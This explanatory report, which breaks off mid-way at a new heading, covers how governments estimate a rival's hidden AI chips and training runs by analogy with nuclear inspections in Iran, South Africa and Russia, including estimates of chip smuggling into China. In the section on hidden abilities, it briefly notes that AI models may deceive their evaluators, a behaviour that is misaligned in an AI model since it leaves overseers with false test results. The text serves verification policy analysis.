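# Estimating hidden AI training and capabilities when monitoring is weak

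## What is being estimated, and how does monitoring fail?

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence need to know roughly how far their rivals have got but can see only part of the work. Although companies publish models, papers and accounts, nobody publishes what a military data centre is training or how many chips smugglers have brought into a country. Estimating hidden AI training means putting numbers on how much computing hardware a rival may have, what it could train with that hardware, and what the resulting system could do. The target is usually a hidden project, meaning an AI development effort that its owner conceals from other governments or from inspectors.

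A government acts on such a number even if it never states one. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Chinese firms were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under American licences, because they were trying to build their own. He gave a loose estimate that they were "probably many years behind", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks President Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more room to approve talks with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If the true gap were six months, both the export rules and the talks might look different.

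### How a model is made

Work on a large AI model starts with chips that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Operators install thousands of them in a data centre, a building with enough electricity, cooling and fast cabling for the chips to work as one machine. The developer then carries out a training run to set the model's weights, the long list of numbers that make up the model. The weights start out more or less random. For weeks or months, the chips repeatedly pass text or other data through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error.

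Developers then train the model further by showing it examples of good answers, or by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever worked. This later stage can change a model's abilities a great deal, so "training run" covers any computation that produces or substantially changes a model. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Producing one answer takes far less computation than training the model, but a company with millions of users needs many chips for inference.

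The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers held in the computer's version of scientific notation. Analysts give the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Because developers use many kinds of chip, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training. The size of a run then follows from a multiplication:

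total FLOP = H100e × 10^15 × share of top speed achieved × seconds

Ten thousand H100e running for 100 days at 35 percent of their top speed perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and 5,000 running for 200 days at the same percentage of top speed perform just as many. An analyst who knows the exact number of chips still has to guess how long they ran and at what fraction of their top speed. The H100e figure also leaves out memory and cabling, so two stocks with the same H100e count may not be equally good for training.

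Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute (computing power, or the amount of computation used). If a laboratory finds a method that reaches the same test results with half the compute, its efficiency has doubled, and 5,000 chips can now do what 10,000 did before. Because such a method is knowledge, it can spread through publication, theft or employees who change jobs.

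Estimators usually begin with hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues for checking compute because frontier AI requires it, it takes up physical space, others can count and restrict it, and few companies have much of it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC alone makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. The Board also estimated that training compute had doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, though its data came from 2022 and 2023. Data and algorithms are much harder to count or restrict because anyone can copy them.

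### Four things that may be hidden

The most obvious thing to estimate is a hidden stock of chips. An owner can buy chips from smugglers, have them made domestically, put them in a building that outsiders have not linked to AI, or spread them across many sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, gives inspectors the task of ruling out both hidden data centres and large collections of scattered chips.

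A training run can also be hidden on known chips. Analysts may know a data centre's location and approximate size without knowing whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model, and the building looks the same in satellite images either way. Renting makes training harder to trace, because the developer need not own the chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power without importing any hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board had named renting in another jurisdiction as a way around checks that rely on where chips are or where they were shipped. Baker and colleagues give inspectors two separate tasks, finding secret data centres and accounting for how the known ones are used.

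A finished model's weights are a file, and a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer can train a model openly and withhold the result. A state may also have a capable model that chip counts miss because it stole the weights or downloaded them legally instead of training the model itself. Some companies release their weights, and Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the original developer can do little to control or withdraw such a model once others have copied it. Distillation, the use of one model's outputs to help train another, gives a developer some of the benefit of a rival's computation.

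Finally, a well-known model may have hidden abilities, even if no one is concealing them. A model's performance depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training used to bring out what it can do, and testers find only the abilities they look for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observed that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, now lists models deceiving their evaluators as a risk in its AI safety framework. A developer could therefore report a test result in good faith and still be wrong about its own system.

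Evidence about one of these things can reveal very little about another. If inspectors counted every chip in a country, the count would give an upper limit on what the country could have trained with them. But it would not show whether somebody had stolen a model or what the country's best public model can do with better tools.

### Three ways to lose sight

Monitoring is degraded when some sources of information about a rival are missing, blocked or no longer trusted. The evidence analysts still have depends on how the monitoring became degraded.

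When no agreement has ever given access, the analyst relies on national technical means (monitoring from outside the country, such as satellites and signals interception), along with spies, customs records, company accounts and whatever the rival publishes. Baker and colleagues count intelligence work among their six possible layers of verification. Its main advantage is that a state may be able to do it alone, but they rate its effectiveness as unclear, and other countries have trouble checking the findings. They class satellite images and open sources as supplements, less robust than the main layers. Without an inspected starting point, the analyst works mostly from limits on how many chips the rival could have made or imported and how much electricity it could have supplied to them.

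Elsewhere, an agreement lets inspectors in, but only at sites the rival has declared. The analyst may then know those sites very well, but has to estimate the number of undeclared chips by subtracting the declared count from an estimate of the country's total. Suppose (the figures are invented) that production and trade records point to 1,000,000 H100e in a country, give or take 100,000, and that inspectors count exactly 950,000 at declared sites. The difference is 50,000, but the uncertainty in the total means the number of undeclared chips could be anywhere from zero to 150,000. Only a better estimate of the total would narrow that range, because the declared count is already exact.

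China's domestic rules have a similar gap, even though they govern the country's own companies. Zhao explained that the binding duties fall on firms that offer a generative AI service to the public. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind such a service, but if a model never reaches the public, they have no service provider to question. Releasing the weights alone may not clearly count as providing a service.

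In the remaining case, inspectors had access and then lost it, as nuclear inspectors did in Iran. The analyst can project forward from the last verified stock. Suppose that stock was 100,000 H100e and the rival could be adding between 2,000 and 10,000 a month. The stock would be between 124,000 and 220,000 after one year, and between 148,000 and 340,000 after two. The baseline is still as reliable as when it was verified, but it narrows the estimate of the current stock less as time passes.

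Losing access gives the analyst some information. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and they suggest that an AI agreement could work the same way. That presumption may justify a response, but the analyst would still not know whether the rival has concealed a thousand chips or a hundred thousand.

Access can also fail without anyone noticing. Proposed tools for AI agreements include security features built into chips, and taps and sensors attached to them. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to be able to get around these until research has advanced considerably. If inspectors learn in June that someone has been feeding a sensor false readings, they won't know the date of their baseline until they work out when the false readings began.

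### The estimate and the number acted on

People often confuse the best estimate with the planning assumption. The best estimate is the analyst's probability distribution for the true value, with no margin added for caution. The planning assumption is the single value a decision-maker acts on, which they may deliberately set above the best estimate.

Suppose the drive to the airport usually takes 40 minutes, but one day in twenty it takes 75 or longer. A traveller who must not miss the plane sensibly allows 75 minutes, but that doesn't mean the drive usually takes that long. If the traveller tells a friend that it does, and the friend is also cautious, the friend will add another half hour and leave far too early, even though both of their choices felt reasonable.

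In the example of the country with 950,000 declared chips, an analyst might think 50,000 hidden chips is the most likely figure, while a minister might prepare for 150,000. Both can be right, because the analyst is estimating and the minister is planning for a worse case. The estimate becomes distorted if analysts later treat the minister's figure as a finding, or if each office that handles it adds its own margin. Some methods of choosing a margin are better than others.

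### Where things stood in December 2026

No public agreement gave any state verified knowledge of another state's AI training. The United States and China had no access at all to each other's training, and each relied on its own intelligence, trade data and what the other side's companies chose to release.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to hold a new round of AI safety talks. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place in September, within existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits. It called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI. Beijing's text described the same two measures but called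 the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints both texts. Neither passage mentions declarations of chips, notice of training runs or inspections. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

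The US-China AI dialogue helps a little in estimating a hidden project. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argued in July that such talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They may well be right, since diplomats learn from which questions the other side asks and which it avoids. But diplomats hear only what the other government has decided to say, and they have no means of checking it.

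The incident channel would carry news of events, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network, and so help one side assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. It would not cover chip stocks or training that goes to plan, and a government hiding a project has every reason not to report the project's accidents. Before the November meeting, Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether the text even defined an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel.

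That meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, changed little. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would share best practices for testing advanced models, according to *Trump's Treasury Secretary* (Mint). Afterwards both governments promised more cooperation on AI, and *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) reported no major breakthrough. Bessent reported an understanding that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. No written statement from the talks included it, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA), and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (TechRadar) noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

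Oversight inside the United States was growing faster. The companies that signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The auditors are to oversee the safety of American models, and the reported terms include no duty to share anything with Beijing.

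Even willing governments would lack some of the tools for verification. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer described the science of verification as "nascent", with no clarity yet on what is technically possible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board had found the same uncertainty when it asked experts about checks built into computing hardware for use between states. The most optimistic thought that production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

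## How do nuclear inspectors estimate what they can no longer see?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors lost their access in Iran, has spent decades developing ways to estimate stocks of nuclear material that a state may be hiding. It checks that states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. This section mostly concerns uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. To raise that share, a state usually turns the uranium into a gas and spins it through linked groups of centrifuges called cascades. The IAEA classes uranium with 20 percent or more uranium-235 as highly enriched, and weapons generally use about 90 percent.

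### Keeping the books

Material accounting resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. Inspectors take the amount at the last physical count, add whatever has arrived, subtract whatever has left, and compare the result with a new count:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Even when nobody has diverted material, a plant's accounts rarely balance exactly, because scales are imperfect and some material clings to pipes and filters. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium-235, receives 2,000 kg, ships 1,980 kg and counts 512 kg at the end. It should have 520 kg, so 8 kg are missing. If its measurement errors are typically about 6 kg, that gap is little reason to suspect diversion.

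Inspectors use the "significant quantity" to decide how large a gap matters. The IAEA defines it as roughly the amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. The value is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium below 20 percent uranium-235, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, the value is 75 kg of uranium-235.

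If inspectors at the invented plant set their alarm to go off falsely one year in twenty, they would catch a theft of 25 kg more than 99 percent of the time. At a plant ten times the size, with measurement errors ten times as large, the same rule would catch the same theft only about 11 percent of the time. The IAEA lists hiding a loss within ordinary measurement error as one way to conceal a diversion. Inspectors therefore supplement the bookkeeping with seals, cameras and visits.

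A state might also take a large amount of nuclear material at once and try to finish a weapon before the inspectors come back. The IAEA estimates that making bomb components would take 7 to 10 days from highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from a highly enriched uranium compound, and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium. It aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

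Governments and analysts often talk instead about breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it had decided to. It doesn't include the time needed to build the bomb. Breakout time depends on how much uranium the state already has, how enriched it is, and how many centrifuges are working. The existing stock matters a great deal because most of the enrichment work comes early. By the standard formula, enriching uranium from 60 to 90 percent takes about a hundredth of the work of enriching natural uranium to 90 percent, so a state with plenty of uranium at 60 percent can have a short breakout time with few centrifuges.

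### How Iran went out of view

Inspectors don't remeasure everything on every visit. If a seal is intact and the camera has recorded no one opening the container, they can rely on the earlier measurement. They call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. In Iran, they lost it for different things at different times.

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted extra inspections and limits on its nuclear work. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began dropping its commitments in 2019. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped the extra inspections. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants under an older agreement, but they could no longer visit the workshops where Iran made centrifuges. In June 2022, Iran removed the cameras and other monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)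 concluded that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges and would not be able to restore it.

The gap in inspectors' knowledge of Iran's centrifuges is permanent. They could count every centrifuge that Iran shows them, but they have no independent record of how many its workshops made while nobody was watching. Uranium is easier to account for, provided that Iran presents it, because inspectors can weigh the stock and compare the result with their last figures.

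Inspectors lost sight of Iran's uranium in June 2025. On 12 June Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined in on 22 June. Iran's foreign minister had written on 13 June that his country would take special measures to protect its nuclear material, and the IAEA had replied that Iran would have to declare any transfer. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors. It still does not know exactly where the new plant is.

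An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 brought inspectors back to a few undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones. Iran terminated the agreement on 20 November. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. By then the IAEA was relying on commercial satellite images for much of its information. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records that in early February the agency had told Iran it could see regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. It could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

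The latest report, dated 13 November 2026, changed little. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant twice in three months and had no information on the status of any other declared facility, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, though this is not a finding that Iran had diverted it. The United States has offered US$20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, so its own knowledge is presumably incomplete too.

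### Projecting from the last count

News reports still give Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent as 440.9 kg, which is an estimate for 13 June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency started with the 408.6 kg in stock on 17 May and added 32.3 kg for the next 27 days, using information from Iran, inspectors' visits and the plants' past output. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the total, so less than 2 percent rested on calculation alone. At 60 percent enrichment, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. Iran also had about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium in gas form.

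The IAEA has published no projection for any later date. Its June 2026 report stated that it could provide no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stock. An outside analyst can still work out a range from three numbers:

highest possible stock = baseline + (highest production rate × time elapsed)

In Iran's case, 32.3 kg in 27 days comes to about 36 kg a month. If the plants had survived and kept producing at that rate, and Iran had used none of the product, the stock would have reached 477 kg after one month, 657 kg after six and 873 kg after twelve. If production had stopped on the first day, the stock would have stayed at 441 kg. An observer with no access cannot tell whether either of these happened or something in between. Each month without inspections would widen the range by 36 kg, which is nearly the 42 kg or so of 60 percent enriched uranium that makes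 up a significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb.

The estimate of 430 kg a year assumes that Iran enriches uranium at a constant rate. If it were installing more centrifuges, and raising its capacity each month by 5 percent of the starting level, it would add about 550 kg in the year. The missing records from the centrifuge workshops therefore affect the uranium estimate too, because they would help inspectors judge how fast the upper limit can rise.

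Multiplying 36 kg a month by seventeen months gives too high a limit because it ignores the supply of feed. While the stock at 60 percent grew by 32.3 kg, the stock at 20 percent fell by 90.4 kg, probably because Iran was feeding it into the cascades that made the 60 percent material. At that pace the remaining 184 kg would have lasted about eight weeks. Iran would then have had to start with uranium enriched to a lower level, which takes longer.

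The largest correction is for the bombing, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew about. Those plants had held over 20,000 centrifuges. Iranian officials say the country no longer enriches uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The most likely amount of new production may well be zero. The top of the range depends on whether Iran has centrifuges that inspectors never saw and somewhere to run them. The unvisited plant at Isfahan is an obvious candidate for the location. The range also extends downwards, because some of the uranium may have been lost in the rubble.

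The IAEA and Western powers believe that most of Iran's old stock of nuclear material is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in June that the "widespread impression" was that it remained near the Isfahan plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The IAEA used to report this stock to the nearest hundred grams. There are good reasons for the impression, and it could be right, but no inspector has checked it.

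If inspectors get back in, they can weigh whatever Iran shows them. But if they found 430 kg, they would still have to work out whether the rest was destroyed in the bombing, is in another tunnel or never existed, and whether Iran had made more in the meantime. For that they would need to reconstruct what happened while they were away.

### Checking South Africa's past

The IAEA has done this once for a country that had built nuclear weapons. South Africa secretly dismantled its bombs, melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991. It signed a safeguards agreement on 16 September and declared its nuclear material the following month, without mentioning a weapons programme. Inspectors could weigh the declared uranium and confirm the figures, but it was harder to establish whether the country had made more and kept it back. After its experience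 in Iraq and North Korea, the agency no longer considered a correct declaration sufficient if it might be incomplete.

The inspectors concentrated on the pilot enrichment plant, which had made highly enriched uranium, with interruptions, from January 1978 until November 1989. They first compared the uranium-235 that went into the plant with the amount that came out in the enriched product and the leftover depleted uranium. The two amounts should have been equal, but they were not. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), a likely cause was that the managers had never set up a formal system for measuring the depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless. This explanation was plausible, but a government hiding enriched uranium could have given the same one.

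The second method was to work out how much enriched uranium the plant could have made. South Africa had to keep records for only five years, but many survived from the mid-1970s. Inspectors went through data on which parts of the plant were running, on feed and product, and on electricity use since 1980. They could check the logbooks against the electricity data because an enrichment plant cannot run without power. Technical reports helped them allow for chemical losses peculiar to this plant's gas mixture. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that further work had greatly reduced the discrepancy in the balance, and judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declared amount.

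An enrichment expert who took part described the work in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. He thought the balance was hopeless because almost all the material was in the depleted uranium, so he relied on the operating history instead. He avoided learning the declared figure until he had given his own estimate. The estimate involved many judgements about losses and downtime, and knowing the declared figure could have unintentionally biased them. He said the team would have had no chance without South African cooperation, including access to people who had run the plant.

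The agency's uranium figures for South Africa held up, but in 1992 it missed what the uranium had been for. Its report that year found no evidence that South Africa's declaration was incomplete, and did not mention a weapons programme that had produced six devices and the uranium core of a seventh. Inspectors had received information about Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, and took samples there. They correctly reported no evidence of nuclear tests at the site, since South Africa never held one. But South Africa had drilled two test shafts there in the 1970s, which the agency described only in its 1993 report, after President de Klerk revealed the programme that March.

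Verification was slow even with South Africa's cooperation and full access. Inspectors were still checking the low-enriched uranium in 1993. The IAEA did not conclude that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use until its statement for 2010, 19 years after the declaration, according to Olli Heinonen in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

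### Russian warheads without inspections

The United States had to make a similar judgement about Russia, a rival with thousands of nuclear weapons and no interest in helping. Their New START treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counting those on deployed long-range missiles plus one for each deployed heavy bomber, however many the bomber could carry. Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year and had to exchange data and give notice of missile movements. Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, and again when it arrived, which made satellite monitoring easier, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

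The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, including the data exchanges, but promised to stay within the limits. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors, according to the US non-profit NTI.

In its report on 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) wrote that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the 1,550-warhead limit, because Russia had been close to the limit at its last data update and had stopped allowing inspections and providing data and notices. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the department's assessments that Russia had engaged in no large-scale activity above the limits, was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024, and might have exceeded it by a small number at times.

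Analysts can do much of the counting from satellite images, because silos, submarines and bombers are large and few. But a missile looks the same from above whether it carries three warheads or four. Inspectors used to check the number at the base. If Russia had 300 missiles with five warheads each, adding one warhead to 60 of them would raise its total from 1,500 to 1,560. That would breach the treaty, but satellite images would show no change. Adding a thousand warheads would probably take months or years of work at many bases, which analysts would have a fair chance of noticing. So the estimate can be good enough to rule out a large military change but not to determine whether Russia is complying with the treaty.

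New START, which expired in February 2026, never covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, so estimates of their number lack an inspected baseline. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* gives an estimate of 1,477 warheads by the Federation of American Scientists and a US admiral's figure of "up to 2,000". The two may not conflict, because "up to 2,000" sounds like an upper limit and 1,477 like a best estimate.

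### Why the methods work

All three cases depend on physical facts about the weapons and their material, including that production is slow. South Africa's pilot plant reached full operation in 1977 and did not have enough highly enriched uranium for one device until the second half of 1979. Iran, with thousands of more advanced centrifuges, was making less than one significant quantity of 60 percent uranium a month in the spring of 2025. A few weeks without access therefore adds only a little uncertainty, and a projection from an old baseline remains useful for some time.

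Inspectors can also estimate production rates, because each type of centrifuge has a maximum output. If they know how many are running, they can work out what a plant could make, as they could from South Africa's logbooks. The number of machines is harder to establish. An Iran International report cited an independent estimate of about 22,000 centrifuges installed in Iran before the strikes, about 14,700 of them advanced models. Neither this figure nor the IAEA's includes machines that may have gone from a workshop into storage.

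Large enrichment plants need halls, power lines and a steady supply of uranium, all of which outsiders can look for. The finished material is much harder to spot. In June 2025 the IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent to within a few kilograms, but it lost track of where the stock was within days, because a few vehicles could carry all of it. Inspectors are much better at setting an upper limit on how much a state could have made than at finding where the material is.

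Finally, the unit of measurement does not change. A kilogram of uranium-235 in 1978 is the same as one in 2026, so the IAEA can use a fixed 25 kg threshold for every country. Better centrifuges would let Iran reach that amount sooner, but would not increase the explosive material in a kilogram it already had. An analyst can also add up kilograms from different plants and years without adjusting for the owner's skill. The same is partly true of AI chips, but hardly true of what a developer can do with them.

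## How many AI chips could be hidden?

An analyst can keep accounts for AI chips much as inspectors do for uranium. For a whole country, the calculation is:

unexplained chips = chips made at home + chips brought in − chips retired − chips traced to known owners

In an invented example, a country has made 500,000 H100e and imported 700,000. Of these, 100,000 have been retired, meaning they failed or their owners scrapped them, and analysts can place 900,000 with known companies. That leaves 200,000 unaccounted for. Some may be in a secret data centre, but others could be in warehouses or in university server rooms that nobody has checked.

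The same subtraction can be done for a single company. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia's own list of equipment at Megaspeed's sites came to about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips. The subtraction doesn't show where they went, so Epoch allows for anything from none to all of them having reached China.

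China can acquire chips through legal imports, domestic production and smuggling. Its companies can also rent chips in other countries, which gives them computing power without adding to China's stock.

### Legal imports and Chinese factories

Legal imports are the easiest to count, because the seller keeps accounts and the US government issues the licences. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with US export limits. Epoch puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the US began requiring a licence. The US lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports. Mahadik reports in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that the Trump administration now lets Nvidia sell China both the H20 and the more powerful H200 and takes 25 percent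 of the proceeds. The number of these chips is much less open to dispute than their usefulness for training.

Domestic production is harder. Factories make chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, and an outsider has to work from wafers to computing power:

H100e made = wafers × chips per wafer × share that work × H100e per chip

Suppose (again with invented figures) that a factory processes 5,000 wafers with 70 chips on each. If 30 percent of the chips work and each is worth 0.4 H100e, the output is 42,000 H100e. If 60 percent work and each is worth 0.6, it is 126,000. An analyst who knows the exact number of wafers, but not which of these cases is true, is therefore unsure of the output by a factor of three.

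The wafer count is uncertain too. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that China produces fewer than 20,000 wafers and aims for 100,000 within two years. Exame doesn't specify whether these figures are monthly or annual, which changes the chip estimate by a factor of twelve. Still, a factory's machines limit how many wafers it can process, which puts a ceiling on the estimate.

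Taiwan's TSMC made some of Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, so an analyst who watched only Chinese factories would have missed them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts Ascend chips made by TSMC as well as by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. TSMC was under investigation over the ones it made.

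Epoch's figures imply that China had legally bought or domestically produced about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025.

### Smuggled chips

Subtraction is of little use for estimating smuggled chips. Epoch's central estimate is that 660,000 H100e have been smuggled, roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which puts the world total near 22 million. A 3 percent error in the world total would be as large as the entire smuggled total. Epoch therefore used evidence about the trade itself, estimating both diversion, when chips leave the legal supply chain, and resale, when someone sells them in China. Every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two estimates should be about the same.

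Epoch listed 12 cases of chip diversion from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They range from a college student with six chips to employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, so two unproven cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the total. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of servers reached China, but Epoch reads other passages as suggesting that prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion did.

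Epoch then made two corrections. It assumed that about 80 percent of the alleged volume was real, with a plausible range of 61 to 94 percent. It also assumed that journalists and prosecutors had found about a quarter of all diversion, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It combined these guesses using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input from its range and works out the total. The median is the middle result, and the 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent.

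A rough version of Epoch's estimate can be worked out by hand. Epoch counted between half and all of the Supermicro hardware, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The midpoints of those ranges, plus the smaller cases, give about 190,000 H100e, and taking 80 percent of that for accuracy leaves about 153,000. If a quarter of smuggled compute was detected, the true total is about 610,000. If 80 percent was detected, the total is 190,000, and if 10 percent was, it is 1.5 million. Epoch's simulation for diversion gave a median of about 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost the entire width of that interval therefore comes from the guess about what share was detected.

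Epoch had no direct evidence for that guess. It drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud, and argued that chip smuggling resembles these more than it resembles drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That is a fair argument, but tax evaders don't usually have a spy agency on their side. Officials describe a team inside China's Ministry of State Security that helps companies buy restricted chips or smuggle them in, according to Buckley and Barnes, in *China’s spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal*. Small purchases are also easy to miss. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted chips, often buried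 in large orders for many products. (Epoch's report is also inconsistent about its range, which is 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. The lower figure would raise the bottom of the hand calculation from 190,000 to about 255,000.)

To estimate smuggling from resale, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. A Wall Street Journal investigation in July 2024 reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores a month later, although its reporter spoke to only 11. Epoch used a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. Following CNAS, it assumed that a typical seller moved between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the H20 ban was in force and the Financial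 Times reported that smugglers had moved over $1 billion in chips. It then scaled the result up, assuming that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find.

The width of the estimated range depends on how the simulation treats individual sellers. If it draws each seller's volume independently, high and low values cancel out and the total looks far too certain. If it draws one average and applies it to every seller, the range becomes unrealistically wide. Epoch compromises by giving all sellers a shared shock, such as a good year for the whole market, and then letting each seller's volume vary. This produced a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

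The published figure of 660,000 H100e (interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) is an average of the two estimates, with more weight on the diversion estimate. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 at the median, about a fifth at the bottom of the interval, and more than half at the top.

The combined interval is narrower than either of the two behind it, which Epoch acknowledges is an effect of averaging the draws. The narrowing would be fully justified if the errors in the two estimates were independent. But five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and both sets depend heavily on what reporters could find, so the two estimates could easily be too low together. A cautious reader therefore has reason to use the wider ranges. Epoch calls it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, but its model gives a little more than a 5% chance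 that it isn't.

The 660,000 H100e are not necessarily in hidden projects. Selling the chips is legal inside China, and many buyers may be ordinary companies using them openly. The chips are missing from American records, but the Chinese government may know where they are.

### Why CNAS's figure is so much lower

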